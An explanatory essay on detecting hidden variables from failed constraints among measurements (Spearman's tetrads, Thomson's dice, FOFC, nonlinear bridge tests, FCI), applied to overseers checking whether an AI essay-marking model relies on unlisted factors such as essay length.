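# Inferring hidden variables from inconsistencies among measured ones, with uses in AI oversight

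## How can measurements reveal something nobody measured?

A latent variable, also called a hidden variable or a factor, is an unmeasured quantity that affects measured ones, which are called observed variables. Psychologists began inferring latent variables from test scores at the start of the twentieth century, and economists, biologists and computer scientists now do it too. Any account of what causes a set of measurements rules out some patterns in them. If one of those patterns appears anyway, the account is wrong, possibly because it leaves out a cause.

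Inferring hidden variables from inconsistencies among measured ones is useful to people who oversee AI systems, because they tend to describe a system's decisions using the properties they happened to think of, and they may have missed one. The reasoning is easier to follow in a school, where it started.

### Marks that move together

Four pupils might score 40, 50, 60 and 70 in Classics and, in the same order, 50, 40, 70 and 60 in French. Each pupil is a case, meaning one row of the data. The average mark in each subject is 55. The first pupil is 15 below average in Classics and 5 below in French, and multiplying these differences gives (−15) × (−5) = 75. The product is also 75 for each of the other three pupils. The covariance is the average of these products, which here is 75. It is positive when pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in the other, and negative when they tend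 to do worse in the other.

Covariance depends on the marking scale, so statisticians usually divide it by the standard deviation of each set of marks to get the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the average. In this class both standard deviations are √125, so the correlation is 75 divided by 125, or 0.6.

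The psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, published correlations between real marks at a preparatory school:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |

Pupils who do well in English also tend to do well in mathematics, presumably because some pupils are abler or work harder than others, which affects all their subjects. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this kind of guess into a general principle. If two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears among cases where that cause is the same (*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020).

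An invented example shows how the link between exam results vanishes once ability is taken into account. Half of a large class is strong, and each strong pupil passes any exam with probability 0.8. Each pupil in the weaker half passes with probability 0.2. Luck on one exam is unrelated to luck on another. Overall, half the class passes Classics and half passes French. If the two results were unrelated, 25% would pass both, but 34% do. Among the strong pupils, however, 64% pass both, which is exactly 0.8 times 0.8, so within that group a pass in Classics carries no information about French. The same is true within the weak group. Statisticians call this conditional independence, meaning that the two results are independent among pupils of the same ability.

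A causal diagram records such assumptions with arrows from causes to effects. Here, four arrows run from ability to the marks in Classics, French, English and Mathematics. Omitting an arrow is also an assumption. The lack of an arrow between French and English means that neither mark is assumed to affect the other, and including only one common cause means assuming that the subjects share no other cause.

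Suppose that claim is false, because some pupils speak Italian at home, which helps with both French and Latin. Then even among pupils of equal ability, French and Classics marks still rise and fall together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that when two events have two separate common causes, holding one cause fixed leaves a correlation that comes from the other. An unmeasured cause, such as speaking Italian at home, therefore shows up in the data as this remaining correlation.

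### From a diagram to a constraint

Because nobody measured ability, the analyst can't pick out pupils who have the same amount of it. The analyst instead needs a constraint, which is an equation or inequality involving only observed variables that must hold if the causal model assumed in the diagram is true.

Scores in two subjects can't test whether a single ability explains them, because a hidden cause of suitable strength would account for any correlation between them. The encyclopedia entry *Common Cause Principle* similarly observes that defenders of Reichenbach's principle can always appeal to a hidden cause, so a real test has to require more, for instance that one cause explain several correlations at once. With four subjects, a single ability has to explain six correlations.

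Assume, then, that each mark is ability multiplied by some strength (the subject's loading), plus whatever is peculiar to that subject. With marks and ability on a standard scale, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. If Classics has a loading of 0.9, English 0.8 and Mathematics 0.7, then French must correlate most with Classics, less with English and least with Mathematics, whatever its own loading is, provided it is positive. Every subject must rank the others in the same order. That is a constraint, and anyone with the table can check it. Spearman's marks obey it, with Classics at the top, then French, English and Mathematics, and a single tie where French correlates at 0.67 with both English and Mathematics. (The tetrad difference is a stricter version, which fixes ratios as well as order.)

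If the order had changed from one column to the next by more than chance allows, at least one assumption would have been false. The method is to assume a causal model, derive a constraint from it, check whether the data satisfy the constraint, and reject at least one assumption if they don't.

Measurements can reveal something nobody measured only when there is a constraint to check. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013) notes that data can test a causal model only if the model restricts what the data may look like. Some models restrict nothing. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (Pearl, 2013) compares two diagrams with a hidden variable and three observed ones. Neither implies any independence among the observed variables, but one has other consequences that data could contradict, while the other has none. Finding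 every such consequence is difficult. *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (Sachs, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists them all for models with categorical measurements in which no linked group of variables involves more than one hidden common cause.

### What else could have gone wrong

A failed constraint can mean that a variable is missing or that the constraint itself is wrong. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a failed prediction shows only that there is an error somewhere among the assumptions behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune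 in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers posited another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. The equations used to predict the orbit were wrong, and Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually replaced them.

The derivation above assumed that marks rise with ability in a straight line. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) points out that the classical tetrad test makes the same assumption. If French marks level off among the ablest pupils while Mathematics marks keep climbing, the constraint can fail even if ability is the only common cause. The failure would then come from a wrong functional form, as it did with Mercury.

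Noisy measurement is harder to deal with, because its effect depends on the kind of noise. Errors that affect one exam at a time only weaken the correlations. Spearman found a raw correlation of 0.38 between ratings of village children's intelligence and tests of their senses, and his correction for error in both raised it to about 1. But an examiner who marks the French and English papers in a bad mood adds an error that the two subjects share. This looks exactly like another common cause in the data, and in a sense it is one. Noise also matters when the analyst has a measure of ability. Pupils with equal scores on a poor ability test still differ in ability, so their marks in different subjects stay correlated even if ability is all the subjects share.

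The way people are selected into the data can also create patterns. If a school admits pupils on their combined Latin and mathematics marks, for example, the admitted pupils who are good at Latin will be worse than expected at mathematics. Spearman knew of one other comparable set of correlations, from Columbia University, and it followed his ordering only loosely. He attributed this to the students' freedom to choose courses and to put effort where it suited their plans. That explanation was convenient and could well be right, but he gave it in a footnote without testing it.

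Chance can change a correlation a great deal when the sample is small. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to simulate the scores of 36 boys on ten tests, so he knew the true correlation between each pair of tests. For one pair, the true correlation was 0.12, but the simulated scores gave 0.37.

Finally, the diagram may lack an arrow between two observed variables. For example, reading well helps a pupil learn history, and knowing history helps with reading. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* describes a school of thought that explains the positive correlations among mental tests by abilities improving one another in this way, without a general factor. It cites work in which a network model of this sort fitted intelligence data better than models with a general factor.

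So a missing variable is one of several possible explanations, and more data of the same kind may not show whether it is the right one. *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that one set of observations can fit several hidden-variable explanations, which is why every method in the field also relies on something else, such as the order of events in time or an assumption about the shape of the noise.

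### One common cause, or one more

People may infer a single common cause when the constraint holds and an additional common cause when it fails. These inferences need separate arguments, but people often confuse them, and psychologists took decades to learn the difference.

Thomson used dice to argue that a general factor can fit the correlations among tests even when no such factor exists. If you throw ten dice and then rethrow five of them, the two totals will correlate at one half, because half of each total comes from the same dice. Thomson built ten imaginary tests from shared dice, but no die counted towards more than five of them, so nothing in the tests corresponded to a general ability. He and his students threw 5,220 dice. Spearman's criterion, which should equal 1 when a general factor is present, averaged 1.04. Thomson estimated that even a thousand subjects would be too few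 to distinguish his arrangement from a real general factor.

Thomson admitted that he had not arranged the dice at random, and minds may not be structured in the way his arrangement required. The argument went on for years, and *A gaggle of g's*, a later paper unsympathetic to Thomson, calls it less a debate than a "fusillade" from his side. But Thomson concluded only that these calculations could not settle whether general ability was real. A constraint that holds gives some support for one common cause, because a different structure might have broken it. That support is weaker when many other structures would also have satisfied the constraint.

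Thurstone (1934) gave the clearest treatment of the inference from failure in *The Vectors of Mind*. He argued that when the one-factor constraint failed, the correlations needed more than one common factor, and one of these might still be intelligence. He thought believers in general intelligence were wrong to blame the tests, and sceptics were wrong to conclude that general intelligence did not exist. He attributed the many published cases in which one factor was enough to researchers picking tests that shared only one thing, or throwing out the tests that disagreed.

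Spearman's own data contain a good example of a failed prediction that suggests a hidden variable. Two Latin papers correlated at 0.66 and two French papers at 0.71. If a single shared ability explained these results, Latin and French would have correlated at about 0.68, but they averaged only 0.59. Spearman concluded that each language also involved something of its own, which he could describe only as some mixture of talent and favourable circumstances. Thurstone's reading of such failures as signs of a missing factor is sensible, but it assumes that the relationships are linear, the sampling is sound and the model's other assumptions hold, so these need to be checked first.

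### The overseer's question

Suppose a school has an AI model mark essays for argument, clarity, accuracy and originality. To find out what drives the marks, an overseer scores every essay for spelling, structure and use of evidence. These three properties are the concept set, the human-understandable properties the overseer uses to try to explain the model's decisions. Suppose the model also favours long essays. Length is then an omitted factor, one that influences the decisions but is not in the concept set. Among essays with identical scores for spelling, structure and evidence, the four marks would still rise and fall together. Could an overseer who never thought of length tell from this that something is missing?

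The possible explanations from the schoolroom example all apply here too. For example, if the overseer's spelling scores are noisy, essays with equal scores still differ in spelling, so the four marks will stay correlated even if nothing is missing from the list.

Short lists are a realistic worry. Some researchers build concept-based models, which predict a set of listed concepts from an input and then base their decision on those. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls a concept set incomplete when it cannot fully explain the task. For example, a list for recognising reptiles might lack scales. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that incomplete sets are typical with real data, and recommends letting information from outside the list reach the decision because the model otherwise performs badly. An overseer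 who reads only the listed concepts would then, by design, miss some of the information behind the decision.

However, a list of concepts can leave out a property that matters for the task without leaving out anything the model relies on, and the overseer wants to know what the model relies on. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested models on pictures of robots with one relevant concept, the shape of the feet, deliberately left off the list. One type of model encoded foot shape internally but made little use of it.

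The answer also depends on what counts as a case. In the robot study, a case is one input picture, so a hidden variable is something that differs between pictures. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI judges, which are models that score the outputs of other models. Each case is one answer scored by several judges, and the hidden variables are the answer's true quality and things like wordiness that sway many judges at once. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats whole models as cases. It uses the results of 192 models on eight safety tests. A single factor fitted those results badly, and three fitted them much better. These factors are traits on which models differ, such as how strictly they refuse requests.

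A factor that explains differences between individuals should not be assumed to explain changes within one individual. Psychologists have met this problem with people. Height and weight correlate positively both across people and within a growing child. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* calls variables ergodic when their correlations match in this way, but many variables do not meet this condition. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that in all six samples compared, more fearful people avoided more, while some individuals, followed over time, showed no such link and a few showed the reverse. Similarly, a trait that separates strict models from lenient ones need not be what makes one model refuse one request and grant the next.

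The choice of case also determines which hidden variables can be detected. A cause that is the same in every case produces no variation, and therefore no correlation. If all 192 models shared a quirk to the same degree, comparing them would not reveal it.

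## What do four correlated measurements say about their hidden causes?

Take again the AI model that marks essays for argument, clarity, accuracy and originality. Suppose that the quality of the essay affects all four marks, as ability did in Spearman's model of 1904, and that it is the only thing they share. In symbols, mark number i is

Xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

where F is quality, λᵢ is the mark's loading and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that mark. The peculiar parts are uncorrelated with quality and with one another.

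The correlation between two marks is again the product of their loadings. With the marks and F on a standard scale, the correlation r₁₂ is the average of X₁X₂ over all the essays. Multiplied out, X₁X₂ has four terms. Three contain e₁ or e₂ and average to zero. The fourth is λ₁λ₂F², and F² averages 1, so r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂.

There are three ways to split four marks into two pairs. For each split, multiply the two correlations:

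r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄

This is the tetrad constraint. Checking it doesn't require knowing the loadings or the quality of any essay, because the first three expressions contain only correlations between marks. A tetrad difference is one of these products minus another. There are three such differences, and Silva, Scheines and colleagues note in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (2006) that if two of them are zero, so is the third.

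In Spearman's table of school marks, the three products are fairly close. The correlation between Classics and French times the correlation between English and Mathematics is 0.531, and the other two products are 0.523 and 0.469. Judging whether a gap of 0.06 matters requires a statistical test, and the result depends on the number of pupils.

### A second cause, and where to look for it

Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for argument, 0.8 for clarity, 0.7 for accuracy and 0.6 for originality. The three products are then 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, and each equals 0.3024.

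Now suppose the model also gives long essays higher marks for accuracy and originality. Length is unrelated to quality and has a loading of 0.4 on each of these two marks. It adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to their correlation, which rises from 0.42 to 0.58, and does not change the other five correlations. The first product becomes 0.72 × 0.58 = 0.4176, while the other two stay at 0.3024. Two of the three tetrad differences are now 0.1152, and the third is still zero.

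An overseer who saw this would know that the one-factor model was wrong, but not which pair of marks had something extra in common. The product that stands out contains both r₁₂ and r₃₄, so the pair could just as well be argument and clarity. A model with quality loadings of about 0.77, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.71, plus a second factor loading 0.45 on argument and clarity, gives exactly the same six correlations. More marking on these four scales would not separate the two explanations.

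A fifth mark does separate them. Let the model also mark style, with a loading of 0.5 on quality and none on length. Each set of four marks that includes style has its own three products:

| Marks | Products |
|---|---|
| Argument, clarity, accuracy, style | 0.252, 0.252, 0.252 |
| Argument, clarity, originality, style | 0.216, 0.216, 0.216 |
| Argument, accuracy, originality, style | 0.189, 0.189, 0.261 |
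| Clarity, accuracy, originality, style | 0.168, 0.168, 0.232 |

The constraint fails only in sets that contain both accuracy and originality. If argument and clarity had caused the failures, the constraint would have failed in the first two rows and held in the last two.

This shows where the problem is, but not what kind of problem it is. Perhaps the model marks accuracy first and lets that mark influence the one for originality. An arrow of strength 0.31 from accuracy to originality, with quality's direct effect on originality reduced to 0.38, reproduces the whole five-mark table with no second hidden variable. Silva and colleagues make a similar point with four diagrams for four measurements. The diagrams differ in which measurements affect each other and in how many hidden variables there are, but normally distributed data can't distinguish them.

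### Causes that leave the constraint intact

Some hidden causes never disturb a tetrad. Write μᵢ for the loading of mark i on a second, independent factor. A little algebra gives

r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = (λ₁μ₄ − λ₄μ₁)(λ₂μ₃ − λ₃μ₂)

and the other two differences have the same form with the marks in a different order. The first bracket is zero when marks 1 and 4 respond to the two factors in the same ratio, and the second when marks 2 and 3 do. Working through the combinations, all three differences vanish exactly when at least three of the four marks share one ratio.

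A factor that affects only one mark is therefore undetectable, because the other three marks all have a ratio of zero. It increases that mark's spread without adding to any correlation. For example, if the model's originality marks depended heavily on whether an essay mentioned cats, and its other marks didn't, the four marks would still satisfy the constraint.

A factor that affects every mark in the same proportions as quality is also undetectable. Suppose length had loadings of 0.36, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24, which are 0.4 times the loadings on quality. Every correlation would rise by 16% and all three products would equal 0.407. The analyst would infer one factor with somewhat higher loadings. Exact proportionality would be a coincidence, but something close to it seems quite likely in a case an overseer would particularly want to catch, that of a marker with a general bias toward long essays.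 Length would then affect the marker's overall impression, which affects every mark.

Four marks can have all their tetrads at zero without all measuring the same thing. This can happen when a second factor affects three of the marks in the same proportions as the first factor does, but doesn't affect the fourth. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2003) state more generally in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* that three measurements of one hidden cause and one of another satisfy all three equations, however the two causes are related.

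### A thousand small causes

Thomson raised a more radical objection with dice that mimicked a general factor without containing one. Of the 145 dice in his design, 109 each counted towards only one test, and the other 36 each counted towards two or more. Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244. Thomson compared this design with one that had a real general factor, in the form of 19 dice that counted towards every test. In that design, the same two tests correlate at 0.236. Across all pairs of tests, the correlations in the two designs differed by 0.016 on average.

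Thomson picked his overlaps by hand, but random overlaps work even better, and he later based a theory of ability on them. In an example with a thousand tiny, independent causes, the argument mark is the sum of 810 chosen at random, clarity of 640, accuracy of 490 and originality of 360. Argument and clarity will share about 518 causes, so their correlation will be about 518/√(810 × 640), or 0.72, the same value that the loadings 0.9 and 0.8 gave above. The other five correlations also match, although only about 90 of the thousand causes affect all four marks.

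Correlations alone can't distinguish this picture from a single factor called quality, so an overseer shouldn't conclude that the model has one coherent notion of quality just because the constraint holds. A failure of the constraint is less ambiguous, because a raised correlation between accuracy and originality means that the two marks share more than the rest of the table accounts for, whether quality is one factor or many.

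### How many essays does it take?

In a sample the three products never match exactly. The statistician John Wishart worked out in 1928 how much a tetrad difference varies by chance when the measurements follow a normal distribution. Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2022), in *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, set out the test. For r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ and N cases, the squared standard error is

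[D₁₄D₂₃(N + 1)/(N − 1) − D] / (N − 2)

When the marks are standardised, D₁₄ is 1 − r₁₄², D₂₃ is 1 − r₂₃², and D is the determinant of the full table of correlations. D falls towards zero as the marks become more predictable from one another. The test divides the tetrad difference by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

In the essay example, D₁₄ is 0.708, D₂₃ is 0.686 and D is 0.170. With 200 essays the standard error is 0.040, so a difference of 0.1152 is 2.9 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold of 1.96. The overseer needs about 190 essays to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, and about 180 for the other failing difference, r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₄r₂₃.

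Weaker factors are much harder to find. If length has loadings of 0.2 instead of 0.4, it adds only 0.04 to the correlation, and the tetrad difference shrinks by three quarters to 0.0288. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so it rises to about 2,800, or 2,600 for the other difference. A model can mark thousands of essays cheaply, which gives an AI overseer a large advantage over a psychologist who has to find thousands of schoolchildren.

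For a class of 36, the size that Thomson simulated, the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 for the largest gap in Spearman's table, which is more than the gap itself. A gap of that size would need around 160 pupils to be significant.

The normal approximation in Wishart's test breaks down when all four correlations in a tetrad are zero. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) shows that the usual large-sample test statistic then doesn't follow its textbook distribution. *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* (2018) adds that the approximation is already poor when the correlations are merely weak. Another problem is the number of tests. Twenty measurements have 4,845 sets of four, each with two independent tetrad equations, so testing all 9,690 equations at the 5% level would produce about 485 false alarms on average even if a single factor explained all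 the correlations.

The sociologist Kenneth Bollen addressed two of these difficulties in 1990 with a test that doesn't require normal data and handles many tetrads at once. Kummerfeld and colleagues chose Wishart's test because, they say, alternatives like Bollen's take more computation and seem to have less power, while Wishart's often performs well on large samples that aren't normal.

Bollen and Kwok-fai Ting went on to develop confirmatory tetrad analysis. The analyst writes down a causal model, lists the tetrad differences that it forces to be zero, and tests them jointly, without having to estimate any loadings. *Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions* uses it on a health questionnaire to ask which way the arrows run. Pain might be a result of poor general health, or one of the things that make health poor. If all the answers result from one underlying state, their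 tetrads should vanish. If the answers are causes of that state, nothing forces them to. The method can also compare two models when the tetrads implied by one include all those implied by the other, even where the standard comparison of fit doesn't apply. (Psychologists more often judge a factor model by overall indices of fit, which pool all the discrepancies.)

### Sorting measurements by hidden cause

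So far the analyst has assumed that a single factor underlies all the marks and tested that assumption. When the analyst has many measurements and doesn't know how many hidden variables there are, tetrads can help sort the measurements into groups.

The sorting depends on how many of the three equations hold in each set of four measurements. All three hold when the four measurements share a single cause. Only one holds when measurements 1 and 2 share one cause and measurements 3 and 4 share another, related cause. If the two causes correlate at φ, every correlation between a measurement in one pair and a measurement in the other includes a factor of φ. The products r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ are therefore both multiplied by φ² and stay equal, while r₁₂r₃₄ is unchanged. The broken essay example also fits this description, with accuracy and originality measuring a second kind of quality that correlates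 with the first at 0.85.

The three equations also hold when three measurements share one cause and the fourth has another, so sets of four aren't enough to determine which measurements share a cause. Silva and colleagues solved this with sets of six. Suppose A, B and C test verbal ability and D, E and F test mathematical ability, all with loadings of 0.8, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Two tests of the same ability then correlate at 0.64, and two tests of different abilities at 0.32. All three equations hold for A, B, C and D, and also for A, D, E and F. If A and D shared a hidden cause, that cause would have to account for both results, and r_AB × r_DE would equal r_AD × r_BE. But the first product is 0.41 and the second is 0.10, so A and D must have different causes.

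Silva and colleagues' procedure starts with a link between every two measurements and cuts a link whenever a test like this rules out a shared cause. It then looks for groups in which every member is still linked to every other, and drops measurements until each remaining one reflects just one hidden variable. They prove that, with unlimited data, the procedure finds the right groups under four assumptions. Each variable must be independent of everything it doesn't affect once its direct causes are fixed. No measurement may cause a hidden variable, all relationships must be linear, and separate causal routes must not cancel out exactly. The procedure can find a hidden variable only if at least three measurements reflect it and nothing else.

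FindOneFactorClusters, or FOFC, is a faster successor that Erich Kummerfeld and Joseph Ramsey published in 2016. *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (Wang, 2020) describes how it works. The algorithm searches for pure triples, which are sets of three measurements that satisfy the tetrad equations with any fourth. It merges overlapping triples into groups, reports the largest group, discards any group that shares a member with it, and reports the largest of those left.

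If the correlations between the five essay marks were known exactly, FOFC would find argument, clarity and style as the only pure triple. It would discard accuracy and originality, because every triple that contains one of them fails when the other is added. This suits a psychologist who wants clean measures of quality. But an overseer wants to find the marks that length affects, which are the discarded ones, and so should read the list of discarded marks before the list of groups.

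Silva (2018), in *Measuring Latent Causal Structure*, keeps some of these awkward measurements and marks pairs that appear to share an extra hidden cause. On data from 75 countries, with eleven indicators of industrialization and democracy, the procedure linked indicators to hidden variables correctly, judged against an accepted model. But it missed several of the extra causes shared by pairs, which Silva attributes to the small sample. In a study of depression with 204 people, it found no hidden variable behind three questions on impulsiveness, because two of them barely correlated with anything, and it assigned one question on self-esteem to the wrong group. Missing the extra shared causes is the more discouraging failure for using the procedure to warn about omitted factors.

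Many real measurements are pass or fail, which fits the linear assumption poorly. The equations still hold exactly when the measurements and their one hidden cause all have two values, a result that Wang credits to earlier work. Wang adds other cases. For example, the equations hold approximately if the hidden cause is continuous and each measurement is a continuous score cut at its median. Cutting the four original essay marks this way would turn the three equal products into 0.141, 0.138 and 0.137, differences too small to notice in most samples. The approximation gets worse when the correlations are high or the cut is far from the middle, as it would be for a test that nearly everyone passes. The Tetrad manual's *FOFC* chapter, which documents the current software, gives the more cautious advice that data should be continuous or nearly continuous. It also warns of problems when loadings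 are weak or hidden variables are highly correlated.

### When the relationship curves

The algebra is simpler if marks rise in a straight line with quality, but there is no particular reason to expect an AI model's marks to do so. Even without length bias, accuracy and originality marks might rise faster among the best essays. We can model this by adding 0.283(F² − 1) to each of these two marks, where F is quality, and reducing the part peculiar to each mark to keep its variance the same. If F follows a standard normal distribution, F² is uncorrelated with F and has a variance of 2. The two marks therefore gain a covariance of 2 × 0.283², or 0.16, and their correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.58.

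This is the same table of correlations that the length bias produced. In the correlations, the square of quality acts as a second hidden factor, even though quality is the only cause the marks share. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* shows that, in general, when two of the measurements are curved functions of the hidden variable, the tetrad difference equals the product of their two curvature coefficients, the slopes of the other two measurements, and the variances of the hidden variable and of its square. If only one measurement is curved, the product is zero and there is no false alarm.

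Nonlinearity can also hide a real violation. In another example from the paper, one measurement directly affects a second, and the strength of the effect depends on the hidden variable. All the classical equations still hold, whatever the coefficients are.

The paper's remedy is to replace covariances with what it calls bridge functions. Label the four marks X, Y, Z and W. A bridge function h transforms W so that, among essays of any given quality, h(W) has the same average as Y. Because quality is hidden, the analyst can't look for h directly and instead looks for a function that makes the averages of h(W) and Y agree at every value of Z. Under certain conditions, only one function does this, and it is the bridge function. The analyst then tests whether h(W) and Y also have equal averages at every value of X, which wasn't used to find h. They must if quality is all that connects the four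 marks. The analyst repeats the procedure with a second bridge function, which transforms Z to match Y and is found using W.

When the bridge is a straight line, this procedure reduces to the old one. The slope that makes Y and W agree with respect to Z is cov(Y,Z)/cov(W,Z). Requiring the same slope to work for X gives the tetrad equation cov(Y,X)cov(W,Z) = cov(Y,Z)cov(W,X). When the marks are curved, the bridge can curve too, so curvature alone no longer breaks the constraint.

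One condition is that a bridge exists. Another, called completeness, is roughly that any variation in W shows up in Z and vice versa. This requires W and Z to have equal numbers of categories, so a pass-or-fail mark can't fill one role while a ten-point mark fills the other. The constraint also depends on which mark takes which role, so the paper suggests trying several arrangements.

The paper compared the tests on simulated data, with 1,000 runs per setting. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each test raised an alarm, first with 500 cases and then with 1,000. At the significance level the paper chose, a sound test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

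| Setting | Classical test | Straight bridge | Flexible bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, linear | 4.4, 4.6 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| One cause, mild curvature | 8.5, 15.5 | 1.8, 6.3 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| One cause, stronger curvature | 85.2, 99.5 | 75.8, 99.4 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Weak extra arrow, linear | 73.4, 97.6 | 54.6, 90.6 | 44.8, 86.5 |
| Stronger extra arrow, linear | 100, 100 | 99.9, 100 | 97.4, 100 |

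With stronger curvature the classical test is nearly always wrong, and doubling the data makes it worse, because a larger sample makes the test more likely to reject the straight-line model, which is false. The flexible bridge almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses more real violations. With 500 cases it detected the weak arrow 45% of the time, against 73% for the classical test. The real violations in these simulations were all arrows from one measurement to another in linear data, so none of the five settings combined curvature with a real violation, which is when an overseer would most need the new test.

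The paper also applied the tests to two existing data sets. In one, 301 American schoolchildren took four tests of spatial ability. In the other, 3,997 Canadians rated how justifiable it is to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, dodge a fare, cheat on taxes and take a bribe. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and gender, neither the classical nor the generalized tests rejected the hypothesis that a single factor underlies the four measurements in each data set. The smallest p-value was 0.235, above the 0.05 threshold for rejection. The paper takes this as support for a factor of spatial ability and a factor of honesty.

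That is a generous reading, at least for the schoolchildren. If their four tests had the loadings of the essay example, Wishart's test would have detected a second factor with loadings of 0.2 only about 15% of the time with 301 cases. The Canadian survey is large enough that failing to detect a second factor is stronger evidence against one, but Thomson's objection applies to both data sets. Many overlapping attitudes could produce the same four ratings as a single trait of honesty.

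*Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) handles curved relationships differently. It uses the logarithm of the measurements' joint probability density, and calculates how its slope in one measurement changes as another measurement changes. For marks 1 and 2 against marks 3 and 4, this gives a two-by-two table that replaces the table of covariances. If one hidden variable accounts for every connection between the two pairs, the determinant of the new table is zero. This is a rank constraint, a type of condition that also covers several hidden variables at once. For linear relationships and normal data, the condition is equivalent to the tetrad constraint, and it fits into FOFC with little change.

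The condition allows some strongly nonlinear measurements, such as one that grows exponentially with the hidden variable and its noise. But it requires that, at any fixed value of a measurement, the slope of its log-density changes linearly with the hidden variable. The curved essay marks violate this requirement because their slope contains a term in F². For such cases, Li and colleagues prove only that the error is small when the marks determine quality closely or the curvature is slight. The analyst must also estimate the density and its second derivatives from the data, which is much harder than estimating six correlations.

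## What can causal discovery find when some causes were not measured?

Causal discovery means working out a causal diagram from data. It can reveal a hidden cause from which variables are related and which are not, without using loadings or tetrads. Suppose the overseer of the essay-marking model records four things about each essay: the number of spelling mistakes (A), the model's mark for clarity (B), its mark for accuracy (C) and the number of factual errors (D). In the data, A is related to B, B to C, and C to D. The other three pairs are unrelated.

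It is hard to say what connects the marks for clarity and accuracy. Spelling mistakes are related to clarity, so if clarity affected accuracy, they would be related to accuracy too, and they aren't. By the same reasoning, if accuracy affected clarity, factual errors would be related to clarity, and they aren't. If each mark affected the other, both of these missing relations would be present.

A hidden common cause resolves the conflict. If the model gives long essays higher marks for both clarity and accuracy, the two marks rise and fall together although neither affects the other. No influence passes from A to C or from D to B. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives this pattern as an example where there must be a latent variable between the two middle variables. The argument doesn't require linear relationships or normal distributions.

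Suppose spelling mistakes affect clarity with strength −0.6, factual errors affect accuracy with strength −0.6, and length affects both marks with strength 0.6. The two marks then correlate at 0.36. Spelling mistakes and accuracy are uncorrelated overall, but they correlate at 0.29 among essays with the same clarity mark, because an essay with many mistakes and an ordinary clarity mark is probably long, and length raises the accuracy mark. A variable with two arrows pointing into it, like clarity, is a collider, and holding a collider fixed creates a relation between its causes.

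### What the argument assumes

The tetrad procedure of Silva and colleagues relied on two assumptions that connect the diagram to the data. The causal Markov assumption is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it doesn't affect. The analyst uses it to work out which independences a diagram predicts. Faithfulness is the assumption that there are no other independences. It rules out, for example, those that arise when effects cancel (Ni 2026, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*).

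If we don't assume faithfulness, we can explain the essay data without a hidden cause. Suppose clarity affects accuracy with strength 0.5625, and spelling mistakes also affect accuracy directly, with strength 0.3375. The indirect effect of spelling mistakes on accuracy, through clarity, is −0.6 × 0.5625 = −0.3375, so the two effects cancel. This diagram gives exactly the same six correlations as the one that includes length, so no amount of normally distributed data could distinguish them. But the effects cancel only if the model rewards spelling mistakes by exactly the right amount, which is why most people are willing to assume faithfulness.

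Near-cancellations and weak effects are a bigger practical problem. If A affects B, B affects C, and D affects C, each with strength 0.3, and there is no hidden cause, then A and C correlate at 0.09. With 200 essays, a standard test at the 5% level would miss that correlation about three times in four, although it would nearly always detect the three direct links. An overseer who then concluded that A and C were independent would infer a hidden cause that does not exist. The argument about A, B, C and D therefore needs a sample large enough to distinguish a weak correlation from none.

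### How FCI marks a hidden cause

In the 1990s, Peter Spirtes and colleagues turned this style of argument into an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI). It starts with a link between every pair of variables and cuts a link whenever the two are independent, either outright or with some set of other observed variables held fixed. It then checks each trio in which two unlinked variables are both linked to a third. If FCI cut the link between the first two without holding the third fixed, the third must be a collider, and FCI draws an arrowhead into it from both sides. Further rules fill in more of the marks at the ends of the links.

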